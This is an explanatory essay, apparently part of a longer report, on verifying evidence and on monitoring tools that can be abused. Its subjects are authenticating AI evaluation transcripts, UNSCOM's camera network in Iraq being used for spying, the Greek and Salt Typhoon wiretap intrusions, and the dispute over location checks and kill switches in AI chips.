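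An outside auditor now receives all 400 transcripts in confidence, checks that they produce the published fingerprint and scores them again. The auditor also counts six failures, which refutes the claim that Maria's team changed the results after the test. But someone could still have replaced transcripts before the evaluator computed the fingerprints, or run the test several times and logged only the best attempt. Publishing a fingerprint of the test plan beforehand would make it harder to drop inconvenient questions. To rule out replaced transcripts and repeated runs, the evaluator would need proof of how the test ran, for example from hardware that signs a record of the software it executes.

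A second evaluator can check the result with a new test. It gives the same version of the model 400 new requests of the same kind, and the model complies with seven. If the true rate were 31 in 400, the chance of seeing seven or fewer would be less than one in a million, so the original result was about right. This would reassure a regulator who cares mainly about the model. It would not show what Maria said in the café or rule out tampering, since somebody could in principle have tampered with a test that the model would have passed anyway. The second evaluator also needs proof that it received the same version of the model, and its test might take weeks.

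None of these checks can prove that the video is fake. On launch day the evaluator has only a signed report, a log entry and Maria's denial, which she would also have made if she were guilty. Its best course is probably to say this, ask the auditor to start at once and promise to publish the outcome, good or bad. The log and the auditor have to be in place before the attack, because a fingerprint published after the video appeared would prove very little.

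The evaluator must also decide how publicly to respond. CheckFirst warns journalists that reporting on a single fake can spread it, and advises them to explain the wider campaign if they report on one. ISD would rather they ignore fakes from Operation Overload unless these attract real attention, show a change in tactics or reveal a larger pattern. The choice is harder for an evaluator because its audience is small. A video with two hundred genuine viewers hardly matters in a national election, but it could matter a great deal if one of them is the official deciding whether to allow the model's release. The evaluator could write to that official directly without mentioning the video on its website.

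### When real evidence gets called fake

If Maria's employer, the evaluator, had been guilty and her confession real, it could have called the video a deepfake, and many people would have believed the denial. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. It grows as more people learn about deepfakes, because genuine recordings become easier to dismiss as fake.

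*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician made this false claim. When the evidence was a written report, the false denials raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. They had little effect when participants saw a video of the scandal. The paper also found no fall in general trust in the media.

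The result for video may not last, because the experiments took place before convincing fakes became cheap to make. It also does little to help AI evaluators, whose evidence is mostly text. If someone leaks a genuine transcript in which an unreleased model explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer can say that anyone could have typed it, and a reader has no way to tell whether the transcript is real.

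Signatures and logs work much better here than they did for Maria. If the evaluator signed the transcript or logged its fingerprint at the time of the test, it can show that the leaked text matches its records. The developer could still argue that the test was unfair, but it could no longer plausibly call the transcript a fabrication. However, confidentiality agreements may prevent the evaluator from speaking. METR, for instance, tells its staff not even to deny having access to a model, so it might be unable to confirm a real transcript or disown a forged one. Evaluators could ask developers in advance for an exception that lets them say whether a published document is authentic.

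## How UN monitoring equipment in Iraq was used for spying

The documents used to accuse the IAEA of taking Japanese money were probably forged. In the 1990s, Iraq made an equally damaging accusation, that UN weapons inspectors were spying for the United States and its allies, and press reports later suggested that this was partly true. American agents had apparently built listening equipment into the inspectors' camera network without telling the heads of the inspectorate.

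### UNSCOM and its cameras

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and to assist the IAEA with the nuclear programme. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied.

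Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could also take documents and samples, fly over the country and install remote-controlled equipment. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, calls this the most intrusive international inspection system ever put into practice. Iraq at first rejected the terms as an infringement of its sovereignty, and accepted them only after heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of force.

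UNSCOM also had to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons, which was difficult because much of the equipment needed to make them has peaceful uses. A tank that ferments animal feed can also grow anthrax. UNSCOM therefore planned to watch suspect factories for years, using regular visits, equipment tags, air samplers and video cameras. *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* describes how UNSCOM got its first cameras. In April 1993 it asked for help through the US State Department, and within two weeks Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, delivered video systems for two rocket test sites. *TV link keeps watchful eye on Saddam's bomb factories* (Usborne, 1995) reports about 125 cameras across the country.

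For the first three years, according to the Washington Post reporter Gellman (1999), the cameras recorded onto magnetic tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect it. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the images to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations that boosted the signal. This saved inspectors the drive and let them see suspicious events sooner. If they had collected the tapes every two weeks, for example, an event would have sat on tape for an average of a week before anyone saw it, and Iraq could have moved the equipment by then.

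The date comes from Gellman, but some of the radio links may be older, since the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) already lists a transmitter as part of a typical camera system at missile sites. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling*, a 1996 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, cautions that systems that send live pictures cannot replace trained inspectors on the ground.

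### Antennas hidden in the relay stations

On 2 March 1999 Gellman reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained the radio system were intelligence operatives. They had hidden extra antennas in the relay stations and placed some of the stations near important points in the Iraqi army's communications network.

Iraqi commanders spoke to their infantry and armoured units over microwave links, which send a narrow beam from one tower to the next, usually between hilltops. Aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting the beam because they are rarely in its path. A ground receiver near a tower has a much better chance, and the camera network gave the United States a reason to keep equipment there.

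The system's main designer worked for American military intelligence, and at least two other technicians belonged to the CIA's clandestine service. The designer told UNSCOM so little about his "maintenance" trips that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, a US Air Force colonel. Gellman's sources said the CIA informed Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. It told neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, nor Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded him in 1997. American officials had considered the possibility that discovery might discredit arms control, but they thought discovery was unlikely and the intelligence was worth the risk.

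UNSCOM technicians picked up unexplained bursts of radio signals coming from the ground whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Britain intercepted the agent's message and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency to explain it, but the agency did not.

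Gellman relied on documents describing the operation and on anonymous government employees. A week before his report, a State Department spokesman had dismissed talk of American espionage inside UNSCOM, saying it could only serve Iraqi propaganda. When Gellman asked about the antennas, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat any categorical denial, and one said he could neither confirm nor deny the spying. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Butler's spokesman said Butler knew nothing about it. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, also denied any knowledge, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

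Ekeus at first thought the story could not be true. He told Gellman that Iraqi counterintelligence agents were always taking the relay stations apart and would have recognised a part that did not belong. But in April, in Frontline's American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999), he called the operation "a fatal lack of judgment" by whoever had ordered it. He may have learned more in the meantime, or he may have been judging the operation on the assumption that the story was accurate.

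The same programme provides some indirect support for Gellman. Scott Ritter, an American who led many of UNSCOM's inspections, said that he once uncovered suspicious activity by people working for the United States and reported it to Duelfer, who advised him to stop investigating. But Ritter had by then resigned and fallen out with the US government. Gellman's account is probably right, given its detail and the government's refusal to deny it, but no one has made public the kind of proof that the Dutch produced against the GRU officers in The Hague.

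### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM ran itself

UNSCOM also intercepted Iraqi radio communications for its own purposes, with its leaders' approval, in an operation code-named Shake the Tree. A team of inspectors arrived unannounced at a suspect site while a U-2 photographed the area. If Iraqi units rushed to move something, they coordinated over low-powered radios, and the inspectors recorded them with commercial scanners to learn who was hiding the weapons and how. The CIA supplied listening devices and experienced staff, with Ekeus's knowledge. The Washington Post and the Boston Globe revealed the operation in January 1999, and the US government confirmed it that month.

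Springer points out that, unlike Shake the Tree, the hidden antennas operated without UNSCOM's knowledge and gathered information that had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no use for news about the rotation of Iraqi troops. An American official defended the intercepts as part of a "mosaic" in which any piece might help to explain another, but that reasoning could justify listening to almost anything.

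Even Shake the Tree produced information that an enemy could use. The unit that hid the weapons, Iraq's Special Security Organization, also guarded the president, Saddam Hussein, so a recording that helped inspectors find a missile might also reveal where Saddam slept. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Ritter claimed on Frontline that some bombs hit barracks rooms that only his inspection team could have identified. Butler strongly doubted this because the Pentagon had many other sources, but neither man could prove his case.

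### Why the inspectors wanted intelligence

In August 1995 Iraq admitted in an official letter that it had deliberately concealed banned items and documents, according to the United Nations (1996). It also kept changing its declarations about the nerve agent VX, at first admitting only to laboratory work. In March 1995 it declared that it had made 260 kilograms, and it raised that figure to 3.3 tonnes in November and to about four tonnes by early 1996.

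Iraq also spied on the inspectors. Its agents bugged their hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened in on their radio calls. When Hussein Kamel, the general in charge of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995 and met Ekeus, he recognised Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had planted in UNSCOM. Tucker, who retells this story from a German news magazine, adds that inspectors sometimes reached a supposedly secret target to find that the Iraqis had already cleaned it out.

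Ritter argued that on-site visits and aerial photographs were no longer enough against such an opponent. In Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, he defended the new methods as lawful inspection, not espionage, provided that everyone involved worked only for UNSCOM's chairman. David Kay, who led some of the first nuclear inspections, agreed that inspectors needed satellite photographs and intercepted messages, but he called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil" because spies would eventually use their access for their own purposes.

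UNSCOM did some of its best work without eavesdropping. Western suppliers told it that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, a food for bacteria, in 1988. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraqi officials claimed that the rest had gone to four clinics, all of which had since burned down. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing 17 tons would have lasted them more than eighty years. Iraq later admitted to making anthrax and botulinum toxin. UNSCOM may well have needed intercepts to find weapons that Iraq kept moving, but it also exposed some of Iraq's concealment with records and arithmetic.

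Iraq's deceit gave UNSCOM a reason to listen to the people who were hiding weapons, but it did not justify the hidden antennas. By Gellman's account, the antennas mostly recorded ordinary army traffic, and UNSCOM never received the recordings.

### How the camera network made room for a second use

UNSCOM had little money and relied on donations. One government donated more than 50 cameras, and others sent computers, air samplers and the technicians to install them. UNSCOM and the IAEA expected to need about $25 million for their work in Iraq in 1995, assuming that donors would provide the monitoring equipment and pay the technical staff. This saved the UN money, but the people who understood the equipment answered to the governments that had lent them.

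The radio links then gave those technicians a reason to work far from the factories they were supposed to monitor. Unlike a camera that records to tape, which needs equipment only at the factory, a chain of relays needs towers, power supplies and repeated visits along the whole route. An extra antenna also attracts less attention at a relay station, where antennas are normal, than on the roof of a chemical plant.

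UNSCOM protected the equipment mainly against Iraq. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) mentions sensors that would detect tampering with the cameras. Such a sensor can reveal that an Iraqi technician has opened the case, but not that a supplier installed something extra before closing it. If Ekeus was right, Iraqis opened the relay stations anyway. But someone who opens an unfamiliar device needs a trustworthy plan of what should be inside, and encryption prevents the host from checking what a signal carries. Iraq had no agreed way to check that the relays carried only pictures.

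UNSCOM could not easily check either, because it relied on the American technicians who had built the relays, and they told it little about their work. It had plenty of scientists and engineers but needed people from intelligence services for some tasks. Ritter pointed out, for example, that the UN had no centre for interpreting U-2 photographs. In 1995 UNSCOM reduced its dependence on the CIA by taking the photographs to Israeli analysts, with American permission. The Israelis were helpful, but the connection made Iraq's accusations of spying more plausible, and the FBI later investigated Ritter for espionage. Tucker concluded in 1996 that an international inspectorate needs its own means of gathering and analysing information to stay independent of both the inspected state and its supporters. His example was the U-2, which the United States had lent to UNSCOM.

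As a further check, Swedish engineers could have opened a randomly chosen American relay and compared it with the drawings while Iraqi engineers watched. This would have required more time and a second set of experts, and the Americans might have refused to hand over the drawings. Iraq would also have learned how the equipment worked, which might have helped it fool the cameras.

### The end of UNSCOM and the rules for its successor

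UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let it back. The newspapers first reported the eavesdropping the following month, so their reports cannot have caused the withdrawal, but they did make a return less likely. Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's abolition, and its remaining defenders now had to explain why Iraq should admit an organisation that American spies had used as cover. Even before the scandal, the Washington Institute reported that Ekeus spent more than half his time defending UNSCOM's fairness and maintaining political support for it.

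People who knew UNSCOM well disagreed about who had destroyed it. Ritter partly blamed Iraq and the Security Council, but he mainly blamed Butler and the US government. The US had said in 1997 that sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. Kay blamed Iraq's behaviour and thought Ritter's public revelations had finally destroyed UNSCOM. The Council had also been divided since the early 1990s, because China, France and Russia had economic reasons to want the sanctions eased. The spying was probably one cause among several, and it would have done less damage if the whole Council had still supported UNSCOM.

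On 27 March 1999 a UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that inspections resume and be, if anything, more intrusive. It also said the inspectorate should use UN employees instead of experts lent by governments wherever possible, and limit monitoring to what Security Council resolutions required. Springer connects this advice to the reports of spying. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the criticism did not come only from UNSCOM's enemies.

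In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, after a British and Dutch proposal. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. UNSCOM's inspectors had similar orders, but their own governments paid them, so the more important change was probably who employed the inspectors. Iraqi oil sales funded UNMOVIC, rather than donors. It still accepted intelligence from governments, but its head, Hans Blix, insisted that information should flow only to the inspectors.

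These rules made it harder to recruit experts. UNSCOM had borrowed specialists from national weapons laboratories because few other people could recognise a disguised missile part, and some of these specialists would not leave their careers for a UN contract. Despite the rules, Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when it faced the threat of an American invasion.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

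American and Soviet inspection teams also routinely included people who gathered intelligence, and each side quietly accepted this, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. The article builds on a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Each state needs to see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, but the same information may help it win a war against the other, so each also wants to limit what it reveals. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

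The risk that inspectors will learn military secrets can prevent an agreement that both sides want. In a hypothetical case, a state has 40 military bases, and its rival fears that it might hide a banned missile at one of them. Inspectors who visit *n* bases chosen at random have an *n*/40 chance of finding the missile. The rival will sign only if that chance is at least one half, which requires at least 20 visits. The host will allow at most 12, because inspectors who see more of its air defences would learn how to defeat them. Twelve visits would give the rival only a 30% chance, so it doesn't sign and the arms race continues.

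The host might accept 25 visits if inspectors could see less at each base, and any number from 20 to 25 would then satisfy both sides. The host needs what the article calls "demonstrable control", meaning that a monitoring tool collects only the agreed information and the host can confirm this. The host can choose a human inspector's route and confiscate the notes, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera gives the host more control because the two sides can agree on its position and resolution.

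Iraq knew where UNSCOM's cameras pointed but could not confirm that the relays carried only camera footage. Proving that a tool is harmless can also reveal how it works, which its owner may want to keep secret. Old and familiar technology has an advantage because the host already knows what it can do. For the same reason, the article's outlook for using AI to analyse inspection data is pessimistic. AI could search far more data for signs of cheating, but the host would find it hard to know what else the analysis had revealed.

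Some information helps an attacker no matter how carefully inspectors collect it. If a host has to tell inspectors where its bases are, a rival can use the list to choose targets. This risk disappears only if the rival already has the information. For example, a state that can count large missiles by satellite learns nothing new from an agreement that relies on the same pictures. Otherwise, the parties can try to build devices that reveal only one agreed answer.

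Iraq differs from these cases because it had lost a war and could not simply refuse to sign. But a state that has to accept inspectors can still obstruct them. Some of Iraq's obstruction protected banned weapons, and some may have protected Saddam Hussein's life, and outsiders could not easily tell which was which. Obstruction is harder to interpret when inspectors also spy, because even a state with no banned weapons then has a good reason to deny them access.

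### Iran's accusations against the IAEA in 2025

In May 2025 the IAEA accused Iran of collecting the agency's confidential files. It then faced accusations like Iraq's. On 12 June its board of governors declared Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Iranian officials said the agency's reporting had given the attackers a pretext. Iranian media also claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the agency passing scientists' names to Israel. Nobody outside Iran has publicly verified these documents.

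IAEA director general Rafael Grossi called it absurd to think that an agency report had caused the war, and said the report had contained little new. During the bombing, he said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had said so too late.

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July, and the inspectors still in the country left two days later. Some returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power plant, and others later visited undamaged sites. By November, inspectors still had not been able to inspect the bombed enrichment plants or check what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

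Israel and the United States had satellites and spies of their own, so the bombing does not show that inspectors had leaked anything. But Iran had a reason for caution even without a leak. If inspectors had entered a damaged tunnel and truthfully reported that the uranium was still there, their report would have reassured governments that nobody had moved it, but also shown the Israeli air force where to aim next.

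## Hijacked wiretap systems and the dispute over checks built into AI chips

American technicians had to hide extra antennas in the relay stations of the UN's camera network before they could eavesdrop on the Iraqi army, but telephone networks already contain the means to listen in. Under lawful interception, a telephone company copies a suspect's calls for the police, normally after a court has approved it. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required companies in the United States to build this ability into their networks since 1994, and many other countries have similar laws, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025).

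Intruders took over wiretap functions in Greece in 2004 and gained access to them in the United States two decades later. Both cases bear on a dispute about AI chips. The US Congress wants advanced chips to include a way to check their location, but Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has warned that hackers could exploit built-in controls.

### How intruders tapped the Greek government

In 2004 intruders secretly reprogrammed telephone exchanges, the large computers that connect callers, at Vodafone Greece and tapped about 100 mobile phones. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from hundreds of pages of testimony to the Greek parliament.

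The Swedish company Ericsson had made the exchanges, and its interception system had two parts. The first, inside the exchange, copied a call and sent the copy to a line used by the police. The second was a management program where staff entered each court order. An auditor could compare the taps running in the exchange with the orders in the program, and a tap without an order was probably illegal.

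Vodafone had not bought the interception option, so it did not have the management program. But an upgrade in early 2003 had put the copying software in its exchanges. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate the feature. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, the intruders activated it themselves by installing their own program in three exchanges. The program started taps directly and sent a copy of each call to one of 14 "shadow" phones.

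The dormant function was dangerous because Ericsson's engineers had already written software that could copy a call without the callers noticing. The intruders still needed about 6,500 lines of code to start the taps and hide them, but they did not have to build a wiretapping system from scratch. Vodafone's staff also had no court orders to process, so they probably had little reason to look at that part of the exchange.

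The program kept the tapped numbers in its own memory and left the interception software out of the list of running processes. A secret command could turn off the exchange's log. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect the program also falsified the checksums, the short codes technicians use to check whether software has changed. The management program might not have helped Vodafone much, because the illegal taps never appeared in the register an auditor would have checked.

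The intruders were discovered because an update they made to their program on 24 January 2005 accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. Ericsson's engineers examined memory snapshots that the exchanges took regularly, and found the list of tapped numbers.

### Why the Greek inquiry failed

The snapshots showed who had called whom and when, but not who had installed the program. The exchanges' transaction logs might have shown this, but Vodafone kept them for only five days because it needed the space for billing data. Any record of the August installation was gone more than five months before the first text message failed.

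Vodafone then lost more evidence. On 8 March 2005 its chief executive ordered technicians to remove the program. The removal almost certainly warned the intruders to switch off the shadow phones before the police could locate them. In July the company upgraded two of the three servers staff used to reach the exchange management system, erasing access logs that nobody had backed up. Vodafone later destroyed a visitors' book under its normal six-month rule. According to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the January failure had a visitor's badge, so the book might have contained their name.

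Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in July 2007, nobody had publicly established who was responsible for the wiretapping. Some people suspected an American intelligence agency, and others suspected employees of Vodafone or of a Greek contractor that wrote much of the software for Ericsson's exchanges.

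According to Spinellis, the security researcher Matt Blaze, who discussed the case in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007), saw it as evidence that built-in interception functions invite abuse. Another researcher, Steven Bellovin, agreed but put more weight on logs and procedures. A company can't investigate the misuse of such a powerful function if it keeps no record of who used it.

### Salt Typhoon

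In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon. China denies involvement.

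At several American companies, the hackers reached "lawful intercept" systems, which store wiretap requests. They also targeted the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 election campaign. US officials have since alleged that the hackers also stole audio intercepts, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, a November 2026 Reuters report.

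A list of wiretap requests can be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the calls themselves. If one of its agents is on the list, the service knows that the FBI has found that agent, and it can order the agent home or feed the FBI false information. It can also infer that an agent who is not on the list may be safe, though only from that kind of surveillance at that company.

EPIC's *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), from an American privacy group, describes a widespread belief that CALEA, the law that requires these systems, made the attack possible. But a senior FBI official said in December 2024 that although the hackers had accessed the interception systems, they had not necessarily used them to get in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of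 the companies, the official said, they had explored other parts of the network first.

Salt Typhoon seems to have entered the networks through ordinary weaknesses. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, blames publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The interception law therefore probably did not let the hackers in, but it had ensured that each network held something very valuable to a spy.

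Estimates of the damage use different measures. Nine American telecommunications companies are publicly known victims, the last added by the White House in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The FBI has notified at least 600 organisations that Salt Typhoon had shown interest in their systems, though it did not necessarily get into all of them. Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data* puts the number of American organisations compromised at around 200. In February 2026, the FBI gave its most recent estimate, that the intrusions have affected more than 80 countries. The official who gave it said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026).

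In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged telecom companies to secure their whole networks against illegal interception, which in its view meant basic steps such as changing default passwords. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November, arguing that the law covers only the part of a network where lawful wiretaps take place, and that companies had agreed to improve their security voluntarily.

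The police end of the system is vulnerable too. In February 2026 the FBI found an intruder in a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The intruder got in through a third party and probably saw the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) notes that the suspected link to China remains unconfirmed.

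### Why interception functions attract intruders

In Greece, intruders needed to compromise only a few telephone exchanges to listen to officials' calls. Infecting the phones of 100 officials would instead mean 100 owners who might notice. Interception software concentrates access in this way because the police may need to tap any customer, so the software must be able to reach every customer's calls.

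The software also needs high privilege, meaning permission to do things that ordinary programs cannot, because it has to be able to read any call. Least privilege can limit which employees may start a tap, but limits on employees don't stop an attacker who controls the software.

CALEA also requires companies to carry out interception unobtrusively and to protect information about the government's surveillance. If every engineer at a telephone company could see the current taps, one of them might warn a suspect. But restricting access also leaves fewer people who can notice a tap that no court ordered.

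### The argument over exceptional access

Mobile networks encrypt calls between the phone and the nearest mast, but not inside the phone company's core network, which is why the Greek intruders attacked the exchanges. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, which only the users' own devices can undo, so the police can't get readable messages from the company that runs the app. Some governments have therefore asked for exceptional access, a guaranteed way for investigators to read encrypted data.

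In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze and Bellovin, argued that nobody knows how to give governments access to encrypted data safely. Modern apps delete each encryption key soon after using it, so that someone who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. An access system would have to keep a key somewhere, which would undo that protection. It would also make software more complicated and so more prone to mistakes. Whoever held the keys would become a target for spies and criminals who wanted the data. They also asked which governments would get access, because a company that complied with American police would soon face the same demand from Chinese police.

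Governments reply that a court order should give investigators access to the evidence it covers. Congress passed CALEA so that police could still carry out authorised surveillance as technology changed. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued in 2014 and 2015 that encryption increasingly prevented investigators with valid warrants from getting evidence. He said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, not a secret way in.

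In 2018, two officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed more specifically that a messaging company could silently add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant. This would leave the encryption unchanged and require no store of keys. But the app would have to hide the extra participant from the people in the conversation, and an intruder who gained control of that function could listen in, much as the Greek intruders did.

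The wiretap cases support the critics' warning about concentrated targets. They are weaker evidence that secure access is impossible, because Salt Typhoon exploited flaws that companies could have fixed. A government can reasonably argue that a well-run network would have kept the hackers out. The 2026 breach at the FBI makes this harder to believe, since few organisations have better reasons to protect a list of surveillance targets. Neither case shows what the police would lose without interception.

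### How a chip could show where it is

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved some there through other countries. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the rules has few staff and must track chips through a long chain of companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of showing that they have not been diverted.

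One option is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key stored inside the chip and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ 150 km × *t*.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. If someone had moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would have taken more than 25 milliseconds even over a perfect connection. The random number stops anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature stops another computer in Singapore from answering for the chip, unless a thief has extracted the key. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, because networks are often slow. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race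 Has a Tracking Problem* that this kind of check has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department could choose inspections or statements from companies instead of such signals. In the version that a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026, the department has up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose a requirement. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, not for surprise visits like those that nuclear inspectors sometimes make.

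Support for the bill grew in November 2026 amid scrutiny of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The Senate had already put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, though the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared it for the final version in early December. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

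### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions, and to American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It gave no public evidence that the H20 had either function. China had an economic reason to raise doubts, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but a buyer could reasonably worry about a law the seller's government was considering.

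Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in "kill switch" would give hackers a single weak point. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s for which the government would have held spare keys. Blaze found a flaw in it in 1994. Reber accepted tools that the owner chooses and controls, such as software that finds or erases a lost phone, but not permanent controls that work without the owner's consent.

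Nvidia also had sales to protect. In the three months to October 2026, it earned $2.4 billion in the Chinese region from less advanced chips while telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Foreign customers may avoid a chip that reports to the US government, and effective checks would also stop sales to buyers who secretly supply smugglers. In May 2025 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

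The industry's technical objections have also become less convincing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

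On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This suggests that tracking is practical for customers who cooperate. It is unclear whether tracking would work against a smuggler who deletes the software, although a chip that stops reporting would give inspectors a reason to visit.

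### How far the wiretap comparison reaches

Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", groups several functions as one threat, but a hijacker could use each one very differently.

The wiretap argument is weak against a function that only reports a chip's location. Such a function needs to use the chip's private key and answer a server, but it does not need to read the chip's memory, so someone who hijacked it could not copy an AI model the way the Greek intruders copied calls. The owner can also know that the function exists and watch the messages it sends. Some risk remains because the central server would hold the locations of thousands of chips, which could help an enemy choose targets if some of them were in secret military sites. An intruder could also falsify the records to hide smuggled chips or make an honest company look like a smuggler.

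If intruders took over the server and marked 10,000 legitimate chips as stolen, a system that can only report would expose the owner to an unpleasant investigation, but the chips would keep working. If the system could also disable chips, the same false entries could shut down a data centre in seconds, along with any hospital or bank that depends on it. Geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside an approved area, carries the same risk. Remote shutdown concentrates power even more than a wiretap system does, and Nvidia's objection applies strongly to it. The possible harm is different, because the Greek and American intruders wanted to go unnoticed, whereas a shutdown is useful mainly for sabotage or blackmail.

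Supporters of the bill say it rules this out. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the sentence it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A company could still add one voluntarily. The sentence also doesn't cover spyware, since a program can secretly copy data without hindering the chip.

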